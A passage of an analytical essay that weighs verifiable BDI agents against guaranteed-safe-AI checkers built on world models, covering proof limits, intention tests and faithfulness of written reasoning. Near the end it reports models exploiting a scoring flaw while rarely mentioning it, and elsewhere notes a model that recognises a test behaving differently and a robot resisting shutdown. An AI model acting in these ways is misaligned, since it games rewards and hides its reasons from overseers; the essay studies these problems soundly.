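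Ladner and Althoff used network verifiers to calculate how far such an imitation can depart from a layer of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, when the wording of the input changes. The gap was substantial in every layer. Retraining the imitation of one layer reduced the proved limit on the gap by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed the same. Part of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which predicted a different next word after 21% of the smallest rewordings. The verifiers could not follow a set of inputs through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff estimated the range of inputs to each layer separately. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves statements about where GPT-2 directs its attention, but only in its first two layers and for variations on five sample inputs.

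The version of GPT-2 in that work has 124 million parameters. Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, has about a trillion, roughly 8,000 times as many. It is also more than 100 million times the size of the transformer that Gross and colleagues analysed from input to output. Andric's largest model is closer to Kimi K2 in size, but its certificates guarantee nothing about new prompts. No one has yet derived a useful safety guarantee for a deployed language model from an account of how it works internally.

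### A BDI agent above learned components

Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher's book *Verifiable Autonomous Systems* (2023) argues instead for keeping the important decisions in a BDI agent that people can read and verify, and using learned components where they work best, such as in recognising objects. This extends the three-layer design that Fisher, Dennis and Webster recommended ten years earlier.

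In *An Agent-based architecture with support to Ethical Decisions*, Alves, Dennis and Fisher apply the approach to a road vehicle. One agent drives according to the traffic rules, an "ethical agent" sends it recommendations, and a human driver can take over. The ethical agent gives a plan 10 points if it keeps other road users safe, 10 if it keeps the passengers safe, and 9 if it obeys the traffic rules.

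Suppose a pedestrian hurries across a junction while the car has a green light. If no car is behind, braking scores 10 and driving on scores 9, so the ethical agent recommends braking. If a car is close behind, the two best plans tie at 10, and the ethical agent asks the human driver to take over. The driver may have only a second or two to respond. The driving agent can also reject a recommendation, so proving that the ethical agent always recommends the safest plan would not guarantee that the car follows it.

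Alves and colleagues had verified an earlier driving agent against some of the rules for junctions. They planned to implement the new design in the BDI language Gwendolen and verify it with AJPF, the model checker for agent programs, but the paper presents only the design.

### When a classifier supplies the beliefs

If a learned classifier tells the driving agent whether a pedestrian is crossing, AJPF could still prove that the car enters the junction only when the agent believes the crossing is clear.

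To conclude that the car never enters the crossing while someone is on it, engineers must also assume that the classifier detects every pedestrian. The proof about the rescue robot relied on a similar assumption, but for a trained classifier it is almost certainly false. If the classifier misses 2% of pedestrians and the misses are independent, there is an 87% chance that the agent will believe an occupied crossing is clear at least once in 100 encounters. Taking another picture may not help, because clothing that causes a miss in one picture will probably cause one in the next. The 2% figure also applies only to conditions like those in which engineers measured it.

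Network verification can't simply supply the missing premise, because no formula defines the images that contain a pedestrian. One set of queries in the 2026 competition avoids this problem with a generator, a network that produces artificial camera images from the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as a single network with five inputs and checks whether the estimate stays close to the true distance.

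The winning tool proved 8 of these 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. Such a proof connects a physical fact to what an agent would believe, which a proof about the agent alone can't do. But it applies only to images that the generator can produce. The generator, which serves as the world model, is also a learned network.

### Language models joined to BDI agents

Several recent projects use language models for tasks that BDI agents do badly, especially understanding ordinary language. *Controlled Yet Natural* (2025) describes an extension of Lilobot, a conversational agent for training child helpline workers. A language model helps interpret the trainee's messages and word the replies, while the rule-based part still controls how the scenario develops. The paper also discusses two other projects. In one, by Pico and colleagues, a language model identifies the emotion in a dialogue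 and the software stores it as a belief. In the other, by Frering and colleagues, a language model turns a person's request into commands for a robot's BDI agent.

Other designs give the learned component more influence. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, in which developers write plans in a restricted form of English. A learned model determines whether the agent's beliefs imply the condition for using a plan, whereas Gwendolen's interpreter does this by exact logical rules. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) also cites work in which language models generate the plans.

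*The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) includes an experiment that reverses the arrangement. The researchers gave a language model a formal description of beliefs, desires and intentions in its prompt, to make its reasoning more consistent and easier to explain. The model still produces the answer, and nothing forces it to follow the description.

The possible proofs depend on what the language model does.

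| Role of the language model | What a proof about the agent can still cover |
|---|---|
| Turns text into beliefs | Which action the agent chooses, given those beliefs |
| Words the agent's replies | What kind of reply the agent chooses, but not its exact content |
| Judges whether a plan applies | What each plan does, but not whether the agent uses it in the right situation |
| Writes new plans | Only the rules that the agent enforces on every plan |
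| Follows a BDI description in its prompt | Nothing about its choices |

### Who makes the decision?

Critics can object that a capable learned component may in effect make the decision. If an agent has one plan for a clear crossing and another for an occupied one, the classifier's output determines what the car does. A language model that suggests plans has even more influence, because it can offer only one, or describe a harmful plan in terms that satisfy the agent's conditions. The symbolic agent would then pass verification even though an unverified system had made the choices.

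Defenders can reply that the agent still limits what the learned component can cause. For example, an agent might pay a company's invoices using a language model that reads each one and reports the supplier and the amount. The agent may pay without human approval only if the supplier is on a fixed list and the amount is at most £500. A model checker can try every kind of report and confirm that none leads to a payment outside these limits. The agent's explicit beliefs also record which report led to each payment. A language model's written reasoning is a less reliable record because it may not match the process that produced the choice.

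The reply works only for conditions that the agent can test without the language model, such as whether a supplier is on a list or an amount is within a limit. If a rule requires the invoice to be genuine and the agent relies on the language model to check this, a proof establishes only that the agent pays when the model classifies the invoice as genuine. As with AgentSpec's rules, permitted actions can also add up to harm. Twenty false invoices for £500 each would cost the company £10,000 unless the agent also had a limit on the daily total.

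A BDI agent with such limits works much like a checker of the language model's proposals, but it can also have its own goals. It can ask for a second opinion, look for a missing document or act to get an urgent invoice paid, and engineers can verify that it does these things whenever it has the relevant beliefs.

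## Which is easier to get right: a model of the world or of the agent?

Engineers can prove that an invoice agent never exceeds its payment limits even if they don't model the suppliers who send the invoices. To prove that the company never loses money to fraud, they would have to model the suppliers too. Fisher, Dennis and Webster think engineers should verify the agent's choices because no one will ever have a precise model of the world. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI reply that the world is often easier to model than a capable agent.

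### Stopping at the agent's beliefs

According to *Verifying autonomous systems*, an agent's decisions are easier to check than the world around it. The control systems beneath the agent can pass through a huge, possibly infinite, range of states, but the agent rarely uses exact sensor values. Instead, it waits for an on/off alert that a threshold has been reached.

As with the rescue robot, engineers check the agent under every combination of perceptions. They add assumptions about the environment only to prove something about the larger system. If an assumption turns out to be wrong, they revise it, and the proof about the agent still holds.

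Checking the agent alone needs no world model, but only because the properties checked are limited to the agent's beliefs, intentions and choices. The article's satellite example shows that stronger claims require modelling parts of the world.

| Claim about the satellite | What engineers must assume about the world |
|---|---|
| Whenever it believes it is off its path, it eventually intends to return | Only that the list of possible perceptions is complete |
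| Eventually it either always believes it is on its path or has told ground control about a problem | Some limits on what can go wrong, though a thruster may fail beyond repair |
| Eventually it always believes it is on its path | Moving to the path leads it to believe it has arrived, and its maintenance procedure preserves that belief |
| Eventually it really is always on its path | All of the previous row, and that its beliefs about its position are correct |

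The first claim resembles those at the top grade of Dalrymple and colleagues' world-model scale, where the specification holds in every possible world. A claim that a program returns a sorted list can also reach this grade, but a claim that two aircraft stay 500 m apart cannot, because in some possible worlds the other pilot pursues and no manoeuvre can keep that distance. A property can reach the top grade by leaving out the world, so the grade means little unless one also knows what the specification covers.

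Even the first claim depends on one physical object, the computer that runs the agent. A proof about an agent's program normally assumes that memory keeps what the program stored there. An attack called RowHammer violates this assumption. A program accesses certain rows of memory so rapidly that bits change in neighbouring rows, which it has no permission to alter.

### The chess argument

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that people may find it much easier to build a readable world model than a readable policy that performs well. For example, the rules of chess are simpler than a policy that plays chess well, and it is much easier to state the axioms of Euclidean geometry than to specify a program that is good at proving theorems from them. They are responding to a rival plan to extract a readable policy from a neural network and prove it safe directly. They accept that this plan may be easier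 where a good world model is out of reach, and that which plan is easier in a given domain is an empirical question.

In chess and geometry, a model of the world is easier to get right because people invented the rules, so nobody has to check by observation that a bishop moves diagonally. The agent is easier to model when it is a heating system. Its policy can be a single line, such as "switch on below 19°C and off above 21°C", while a model that predicts the temperature of every room has to include the walls, the weather and people who open windows.

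The two sides also have different agents in mind. Fisher, Dennis and Webster mean a program that people wrote to be readable, like their aircraft agent with its 44 plans. Dalrymple and colleagues mean a learned system that may have billions of weights. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such weights are "completely intractable to reason about". In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann largely agrees, and says the programme does not seek guarantees about large networks themselves. The chess argument is therefore a good reason to check outputs when only a learned policy performs well enough, but it has little force when a short, readable program would also work.

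Some checks can be hard even when the model is simple. The rules of chess are short, but a proof that a move wins may be too long to check.

### Writing uncertainty into the model

Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world may be too complex or chaotic to model accurately enough. Their first reply is that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee is only as strong as the model justifies. Their simplest version is the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ, which weakens as the number of steps, n, grows. The bound gives the following results for 10,000 steps, which take less than three hours at one step per second.

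| Chance that the model is wrong at each step (ε) | Guaranteed probability of safety over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 37% |
| 0.00001 | 90% |
| 0.000001 | 99% |

These figures are minimums, since a model can be wrong without anyone coming to harm. But engineers need evidence for ε, which they usually have to get by comparing the model's predictions with what happens. If the model makes no errors in 3/ε independent steps, they can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below ε. For ε = 0.000001, this takes three million steps, or about five weeks. In general, a 99% guarantee needs an error-free comparison about 300 times as long as the period it covers. A one-year guarantee would need 300 years of data, or about four months of data from 1,000 similar systems running at once.

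The proof therefore shifts much of the testing from the AI system to the world model, which may save work if many AI systems use the same model. The estimate of ε applies only to conditions like those in the comparison. A new controller may reach states that the old one never did, where the model is less accurate.

Ammann argues that the model can make fewer errors by making less precise predictions. A model that predicts a temperature of exactly 43°C will often be wrong, but one that predicts only that it will stay below 50°C may always be right. Such models, including the coarse ones used in model checking, are called sound overapproximations. They also don't need complete data about the starting conditions, because they can allow for a range of them. But if a model allows for too much, the checker rejects useful actions, as happened when the other aircraft could turn as sharply as ours.

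Ammann supports the claim that a model can leave out detail with the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The researchers represented it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. This shows that a rough model can support good performance, but it is weaker evidence that one can support guarantees. As Ammann says, nobody had certified a limit on the model's error, and a robot can win at table tennis while mispredicting some shots.

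Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans. If an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, they argue, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. However, the AI's knowledge may be as hard to read as the rest of its network, and the guarantee needs a model that people can trust. The checker's task is also harder than the attacker's, because the checker needs a model that covers every plan the attacker might propose, while the attacker only needs to predict the results of one plan that works.

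Their third reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants to guarantee outcomes in another way. The extra statements that Fisher, Dennis and Webster add about sensors and path planning amount to a small world model. But a claim about the agent's choices still requires far fewer assumptions than a claim about physical harm.

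Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, because someone must now show that the world model matches reality. He would rather people did threat modelling, which means listing the dangers and asking directly why each would or wouldn't occur. Like a world model, a threat model depends on what its writers thought to include. A computer can work out consequences of a formal world model that its writers overlooked, but the formal model takes much more effort to write.

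### Bodies, brains and conversations

Among criticisms of world models, Ammann responds at greatest length to Andrew Dickson's article "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety" (2024). Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that any guarantee about the physical world will at best cover a rough approximation of it over a short period. One example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to look for faults in the design of its landing computer, but their results didn't cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in that computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software.

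Living things are harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson says that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Recording the starting conditions is also hard. When researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, the data took up 1.4 petabytes. The effects of a chatbot's answer are hard to model because it might end up in a private email or a political speech, so nobody knows in advance whose reactions to model.

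Agustin Martinez Suñe replies that guaranteed safe AI does not require a failure rate of zero, since the specification can limit the probability of harm. This is true of the 2024 definition, but Dickson was also criticising Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper, which presented proof as a way to ensure that an AI never lies, escapes or invents bioweapons.

In a more substantial reply on viruses, Ammann argues that guaranteeing a virus can't infect people doesn't require a model of the whole body, although predicting how often a particular patient will cough would require an impossible simulation. One could check whether any of the virus's proteins would let it enter a human cell by modelling each of them with each protein on the cell's surface, within a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If the virus had 30 proteins and the cells had 3,000, there would be 90,000 pairs to check.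 The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which also have to enter cells.

This greatly reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. The checker would need a reliable upper bound on how strongly each pair of proteins can interact, and Ammann concedes that the wider plan is too hard for current capabilities. Checking one pair at a time could also miss viruses that use several proteins together, as herpesviruses do. And a DNA sequence can cause harm without being a virus, for example by coding for a toxin.

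Hatfield-Dodds says that proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In a comment on Ammann's article, Omohundro replies that he and Tegmark never proposed to determine automatically which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the synthesis machine would provably make nothing else. This is feasible because it needs no model of biology, but it is narrower than the 2023 paper's proposal that AI systems for biochemical design make only designs that are provably safe for humans. As in the older work on agents, people would still have to check separately what the proof assumes. The proof shows that the machine follows the list, but not that the list is right, just as the aircraft proof shows that the agent follows its beliefs, but not that the beliefs are right.

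Ammann accepts much of the criticism about human behaviour. The approach suits domains that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains. It is less suitable where the outcome depends on what particular individuals do, and Ammann does not consider it a promising way to build safe chatbots. Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested listing the ways a person might behave without assigning probabilities to them. That may work for a pedestrian, whose walking speed is limited, but no comparable limit applies to what someone might do with advice.

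Commenting on the same article, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates restrict the approach to closed, well-understood domains when discussing its feasibility, but appeal to the dangers of advanced AI in general when arguing for its importance. Ammann replies that many narrow applications could add up, especially if they protected critical infrastructure. Another commenter asks what fraction of economically valuable work could meet the conditions, but no one in the discussion gives an estimate.

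They also disagree about whether AI will make the modelling easier. Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs but expects major help with models and specifications only from superintelligence, when it would be too late. Ammann expects AI assistants to suggest parts of a model and find surprising consequences of it, while human experts audit the result. Ammann cites a rise from 26% to 63% in a year on a test of automated theorem proving as evidence of progress. AI systems have since become much better at proofs, as the mathematics of 2026 shows, but Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs.

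### Where assumptions have held and where they have failed

Engineers have written adequate world models by hand where they know or control the environment, and Dalrymple and colleagues cite controllers for aircraft and self-driving cars. For example, the recovery system that saved the unconscious F-16 pilot had to predict only a few seconds ahead, over fixed terrain, and scientists understand how aircraft move. A car's environment is harder to model because other people share the road. Dickson notes that, despite heavy investment, no self-driving car comes with a formal guarantee that it won't crash.

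Verified software has also done well on real vehicles. The American military programme HACMS proved stated properties of a helicopter's software, and expert attackers failed to break in. This shows that the assumptions behind a software proof can hold up on a working helicopter under attack. Ammann's claim that HACMS established that formal methods can feasibly "eliminate all exploitable bugs" is too strong, because the proofs covered only the stated properties, and the evidence that those were the ones that mattered, though good, came from testing. The proofs also concerned only programs and the computers that ran them, so they do not show that anyone can model the air, the terrain or other pilots well enough to prove that a helicopter won't crash.

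Assumptions about a system's surroundings have failed in several ways. The Greenland warning station's model left out the moon, and the traffic lights' model left out slow tractors. RowHammer violated an assumption about memory that programmers had rarely questioned. In 2026, the people running some cybersecurity evaluations of AI agents wrongly assumed that the evaluations were isolated from real systems.

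In each of these cases, the trouble came from something people had left out or taken for granted, not from a slightly inaccurate number. This is a problem for the (1 − ε)ⁿ bound, because an estimate of ε from ordinary operation may not account for an event that has not yet occurred. It also weakens the case for verifying only the agent, since an agent can't respond correctly to a danger its beliefs can't represent.

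Hatfield-Dodds supports monitoring systems for unexpected behaviour, but says this would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. However, the proof guarantees safety only if the model holds, so monitoring is useful for checking whether it still does. Monitoring can't help, though, if the first sign of an error is the accident itself.

### A test for one domain

An experiment could settle whether the world or the agent is easier to model in a particular domain. For a regional electricity grid, engineers could use a world model and two controllers. One controller is a learned system whose actions a checker tests against the world model, and the other is a readable agent whose choices the engineers have verified. The same specification applies to both and limits the probability of a blackout.

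The engineers first run the world model alongside the existing grid for a year and compare its predictions with events every five minutes, which gives 105,120 comparisons. If the grid never does anything the model excludes, and the comparisons are close enough to independent, the engineers can be 95% confident that ε is below about 0.00003. The bound then gives at least 99% for one day, but only about 78% for 30 days. A year of perfect predictions would support a guarantee renewed daily, but not one renewed monthly. The engineers would also have to test the model under unusual conditions that they create deliberately, such as equipment failures and attacks.

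A world model that allows anything to happen is never wrong, so besides accuracy, the engineers have to measure how many useful actions the checker rejects and whether the learned controller still runs the grid more cheaply than the readable agent. For the readable agent, they need to know how often its beliefs about the grid are wrong in ways that could cause a blackout.

If the readable agent meets the limit at a similar cost, there is no reason to attempt the harder modelling task. If only the learned controller is good enough, and the world model passes the tests without making the checker reject too much, then Dalrymple and colleagues are right about that grid. If the model fails and the readable agent's beliefs are too unreliable, neither method can guarantee the outcome. Hatfield-Dodds has said he would love to see a demonstration project, even if it meant losing his bet against the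 approach. ARIA's second round of projects on physical systems might have provided one, but the agency dropped it.

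## Does it matter why the system acted?

Suppose both controllers in the grid comparison keep the risk of a blackout below the limit. Engineers can still find out why the readable agent acted, which they can't do for the learned system. According to *Verifying autonomous systems*, people who analyse ordinary software usually care about what it does and when, but for software that makes its own decisions it is often vital to know why as well. Dalrymple and colleagues don't need to know the reason, because their guarantee holds whatever produced the output.

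### Deliberate and accidental danger

Fisher, Dennis and Webster ask whether a robot that knowingly causes danger is worse than one that causes the same danger by accident. They think the difference can matter, especially to the public, and they warn that few safeguards can protect people from a "vindictive" robot.

With a BDI agent, engineers can tell the two cases apart by looking up what the agent believed when it acted. If it had no belief about the danger, they need to improve its sensors or its model of the surroundings. If it believed the danger was there and went ahead, its plans are at fault. The "never knowingly" proof rules out the second case in advance, for dangers that the agent's beliefs can represent.

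If an approved manoeuvre ends in a collision, the engineers learn that the world model, the specification or the checker was wrong, but not whether the proposer had predicted the collision. They would correct the error either way. But if the proposer chose the manoeuvre to cause the collision, one correction may not be enough, because the proposer may find other errors.

In practice, an agent often knows only that a choice carries some risk, so the choice is neither fully deliberate nor fully accidental. Fisher, Dennis and Webster wanted to extend their method to these choices by verifying that an agent never picks an option it believes is more likely to end badly than the alternatives.

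### One command, two intentions

Suppose two controllers, A and B, each command a dam's spillway gate to open during a flood. The forecast is the same for both commands. It shows the dam surviving undamaged and the water ruining a farm downstream, which therefore draws no water from the reservoir next summer. A opens the gate to protect the dam and accepts the loss of the farm, while B opens it to ruin the farm and so keep summer demand for water low. A checker that permits damage to farmland when the dam is in danger must approve both commands, because the commands and their forecasts are identical.

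Under the doctrine of double effect, a long-standing principle in moral philosophy, A's choice may be permissible and B's is not. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, turned the doctrine into formal conditions that a theorem prover can test. An action complies if:

1. it is not forbidden;
2. its benefits exceed its harms by a set margin;
3. the agent intends at least one of the good effects and none of the bad ones;
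4. the bad effects are not a means to the good ones.

They also describe a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all, but leave it for future work because it requires hard counterfactual reasoning.

They tried the first four conditions on two versions of the trolley problem, a standard puzzle in ethics. A runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In one version, the agent can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the agent can push someone in front of it, which stops the trolley and kills that person. To decide whether one effect is a means to another, the program removes the people and objects involved in the first effect from its description of the situation and tests whether the second effect still follows. Switching still saves the two people when the person on the side track is removed, but nothing stops the trolley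 when the person who would be pushed is removed. The program therefore approved switching and rejected pushing, and took less than three seconds to compute each result.

Only condition 4 separates these two cases, and it concerns what causes what in the world. A checker with a suitable world model could apply it to the output of a black box, so checking outputs can enforce part of the doctrine.

Condition 3 is different because it depends on what the system intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving systems that must each hit either a person or a dog. The systems have the same options and the same utilities (numbers for how good each outcome is), and both hit the dog. But the second has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can, so only the first complies. An intention can't be inferred from the utilities alone. For example, winning a million dollars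 has high utility, but most rational agents don't intend to win it because they know it is out of reach.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that a complete black box is "impossible to verify" against the doctrine. People could ask it what it intends, but they would be relying on an honest answer. Verification requires at least a "gray box", a system whose intentions and prohibitions people can read. Software that plans towards an explicit goal already comes close to this. Dennis and Slavkovik describe another suitable design, HERA, in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*. For each available action, HERA builds a model that records who gains or loses, and who is an end of the action or only a means. It then rules out the actions that break the chosen principle.

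B's intention matters most to the farmer when there is no flood. A would then leave the gate shut, while B would still try to open it. The checker would reject B's command because the dam would not be in danger. As long as the specification covers every such case, B's aim does the farmer no extra harm. A good checker may therefore satisfy people who want the doctrine only as protection against harm, but it will not satisfy those who think that using someone as a means is wrong in itself.

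### Lying and intent in law

Someone who says something false by mistake isn't lying, because a lie in the traditional sense includes an intention to deceive. A checker can compare a chatbot's statements with a trusted reference work and block the false ones. It would block honest mistakes along with lies, and let through true statements that the chatbot selected to mislead.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect that enforcing a rule against lying, like enforcing a rule against advice that a chatbot "believes" to be harmful, would run into the difficulty of extracting beliefs from a black box. The rule on advice could instead forbid whatever really is harmful, but checking that would take a very detailed world model. The choice is again between modelling the agent and modelling the world, and nobody can yet model either well enough to give a guarantee for a general-purpose chatbot.

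Many crimes also require intent, but the law doesn't always separate intended outcomes from side effects the way the doctrine of double effect does. Direct intent covers only outcomes that a person wanted, whether as an end or as a means. Indirect intent also covers the almost certain side effects of what they wanted. If A and B were people, both would have indirect intent to ruin the farm, because both knew that opening the gate would ruin it.

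This makes the two approaches more alike, but they still differ because indirect intent depends on what the defendant foresaw. The checker's forecast shows what the world model predicted, which may differ from what the proposer predicted. The forecast is better evidence against the company that runs the dam, because its staff can't claim they didn't know if they approved a gate opening after seeing a forecast that the farm would flood.

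### Intention as a counterfactual test

In a BDI program, an intention is an item in a data structure. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) argue that BDI frameworks are unsuitable for assessing learned systems because these frameworks usually treat intention as a basic notion and don't combine easily with statistical learning. The paper proposes a definition of intention that doesn't require the system to store its intentions anywhere.

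Roughly, an agent that chose action *a* intended outcome *o* if there is an alternative *a*′ such that

value of *a* ≤ value of *a*′ with *o* guaranteed,

where "value" means the agent's own expected utility. In other words, if the agent could have had the outcome anyway, it would have had no reason to prefer *a*.

In the dam example, suppose A values an undamaged dam at 100 and the loss of the farm at −10. B values low summer demand at 50 and everything else at 0. If the gate stays shut, the dam is damaged and the farm stays dry.

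| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Open the gate | 90 | 50 |
| Keep it shut | 0 | 0 |
| Keep it shut, but the farm floods anyway | −10 | 50 |
| Keep it shut, but the dam stays undamaged anyway | 100 | 0 |
| Outcome intended | Undamaged dam | Flooded farm |

If the farm were going to flood anyway, A would still open the gate, because 90 is more than −10, so A did not intend the flood. B would have no reason to open it, so B did intend the flood. The test covers both ends and means, so it also counts low summer demand as intended by B. For the same reason, a robot that resists being switched off so that it can finish fetching coffee intends to stay on.

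An agent may also act for several reasons, none of which is enough alone. Ward and colleagues give the example of Alice, who donates to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction. The full definition covers a smallest set of outcomes that would remove her reason to donate if they were all guaranteed. That set doesn't include the charity's newsletter, which she also receives.

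To use the definition, one has to know the agent's utilities, its beliefs about what causes what, and the alternatives to compare. The beliefs matter because people can bring about something they want without intending to. In a much-discussed example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis does not know who the pedestrian is, so he does not intend to kill his uncle in that way.

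People can't read the first two in a black box. Even when all three are available, the answer can depend on how someone describes the situation. The definition builds on *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), by Joseph Halpern (who also co-wrote "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI") and Max Kleiman-Weiner. They discuss a trolley problem in which the side track loops back to the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits the person on the loop. If the model has separate variables for "the trolley hits the person" and "the person dies", an agent that pulls the lever intends the collision but not the death. If a single variable covers both, the agent intends the death.

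The choice of alternatives also changes what counts as intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is having no job, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay. They accept that intention depends on the model and that people may disagree about which model is right. In a trial, the prosecution and the defence could each choose the model that suited them.

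### Testing for intention from outside

Ward and colleagues also give a version of their test that relies only on behaviour. Investigators guarantee an outcome and watch whether the system changes its behaviour. If it does, the outcome was part of its reason for acting. They prove that this version agrees with the original if two conditions hold. The system must always act optimally, however the investigators change its environment, and it must switch to a different behaviour only when that is strictly better.

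They apply the test to CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin at the far right of each level. Other researchers had trained an agent on such levels and then put the coin directly in front of it. The agent ignored the coin and kept running to the right, so collecting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end of the level when a coin was placed in front of it, so by this test it did intend to get the coin. Both agents would have picked up the coin on the original levels, so watching them there could not have revealed the difference.

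The results for GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, are less clear. When a user described a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The behavioural test implies that GPT-4 had intended to get an ambulance to the user, which seems right.

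In another exchange, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive. It refused the same request when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make explosives. More likely, the added sentence drew attention to the danger of the request. Telling a language model one new fact also changes the rest of the conversation, whereas researchers can move a coin in a video game and leave everything else alone.

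Engineers could apply the behavioural test to the dam controllers by simulating a flood in which the farm is already under water. A would open the gate and B would keep it shut. If the controller were a small network with readable inputs, a network verifier might prove that it opens the gate in every such case, because the claim concerns only inputs and outputs. Engineers would then know that the controller's choice to open the gate doesn't depend on flooding the farm, without having to find a belief or desire inside it. For large language models, investigators can only test a sample of cases, and a model that recognised the test might behave differently in it.

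### Are the agent's reasons real?

Supporters of BDI agents face an older objection. In "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that programmers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and then assumed the programs understood something. He suggested using a meaningless name such as "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believed the program understood anything.

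The car agent from the earlier proofs accelerates only if it believes "safe". If a programmer replaced "safe" with "G0034" throughout, the model checker would return the same result, because the proof is only about how symbols follow one another.

The defence is that a symbol can get its meaning from its connection to the world. If engineers show that the program stores "G0034" only when the car is far enough from the one in front, the symbol carries that information whatever its name. The assume-guarantee method requires them to show this before anyone draws conclusions about real roads. Otherwise, the claim that an agent never "knowingly" does harm means only that certain entries never occur together in its memory.

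The objection applies more strongly to the double-effect program. For its trolley simulations, the researchers wrote a formula under which the agent ought to save the two people, and the prover derived the agent's intention to save them from that formula. The program also treats a bad effect as unintended whenever it can't derive from its formulas that the agent intended it. An agent whose harmful aim was missing from those formulas would pass that part of condition 3.

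In "Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons" (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that no machine acts for moral reasons. They are mainly concerned with autonomous weapons, which they compare to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but doesn't care about the deaths he causes. They think it would be wrong to send such a soldier to war even if he behaved just like a good one.

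If they are right, a readable agent is no better than a black box in this respect, since neither treats a human life as a reason for anything. Engineers can still use the agent's recorded reasons to find faults and predict what it will do. People can also make the moral judgements themselves and build machines that make none. Dennis and Slavkovik prefer this where possible, because people can then evaluate the moral choices while building the machine. They accept that this won't work where the surroundings are too complex or unpredictable.

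### What written reasoning reveals

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If this text faithfully described how the model reached its answer, people could read a learned system's reasons much as they read a BDI agent's.

Researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what led to their answers in "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025). They added hints to test questions and looked at cases where a model had evidently used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings where a scoring flaw rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of the settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

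Those hints were simple enough to use without writing anything down. Later in 2025, the research organisation METR gave models hints that took more work to use, and found that the models' written reasoning almost always revealed them. A harmful plan that needs many steps may therefore be easier to detect than a simple bias. But this advantage may not last, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that written reasoning had become harder to monitor in its model GPT-6 Astra.

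Finding a bad motive in a system's written reasoning is stronger evidence than finding none. If dam controller B were a language model and wrote that it wanted to ruin the farm, engineers would have good grounds to stop it, but if it wrote only about the dam's safety, they could not conclude that safety was its reason. Reading the network itself is not yet an alternative, because proofs that use a network's internal mechanism have covered only tiny models in full.

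### Evidence for a regulator or a court

Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe certification as a negotiation with a legal authority, in which the applicant tries to show that it has explored and properly dealt with the relevant safety requirements. The safety argument for a conventional aircraft usually stops at the assumption that a pilot with the right information and controls will try to keep the aircraft safe. Nobody can inspect a pilot's intentions, so the authority takes them to be good. Fisher, Dennis and Webster point out that an authority could examine an autonomous agent's intentions in detail, so in this respect it might have better evidence about the agent than about a person.

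The comparison with a licensed pilot also has limits. Fisher says it is clearly impossible to verify that an agent is equivalent to a pilot, and his team checks the agent only against selected Rules of the Air. An examiner can license a human pilot after a fairly small number of tests because the pilot shares the examiner's common sense and wants to survive the flight. Neither a BDI agent nor a neural network comes with these qualities, so the examiner would learn less about either from the same tests.

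After an accident, investigators could get different answers from the two approaches.

| Question | Verified BDI agent | Checked black box |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system know about the danger? | Its stored beliefs show whether it had recorded the danger | Unknown; the forecast shows only what the world model predicted |
| Did it want the harm? | Its goals and plans show what it was pursuing | Unknown, unless behavioural tests reveal it |
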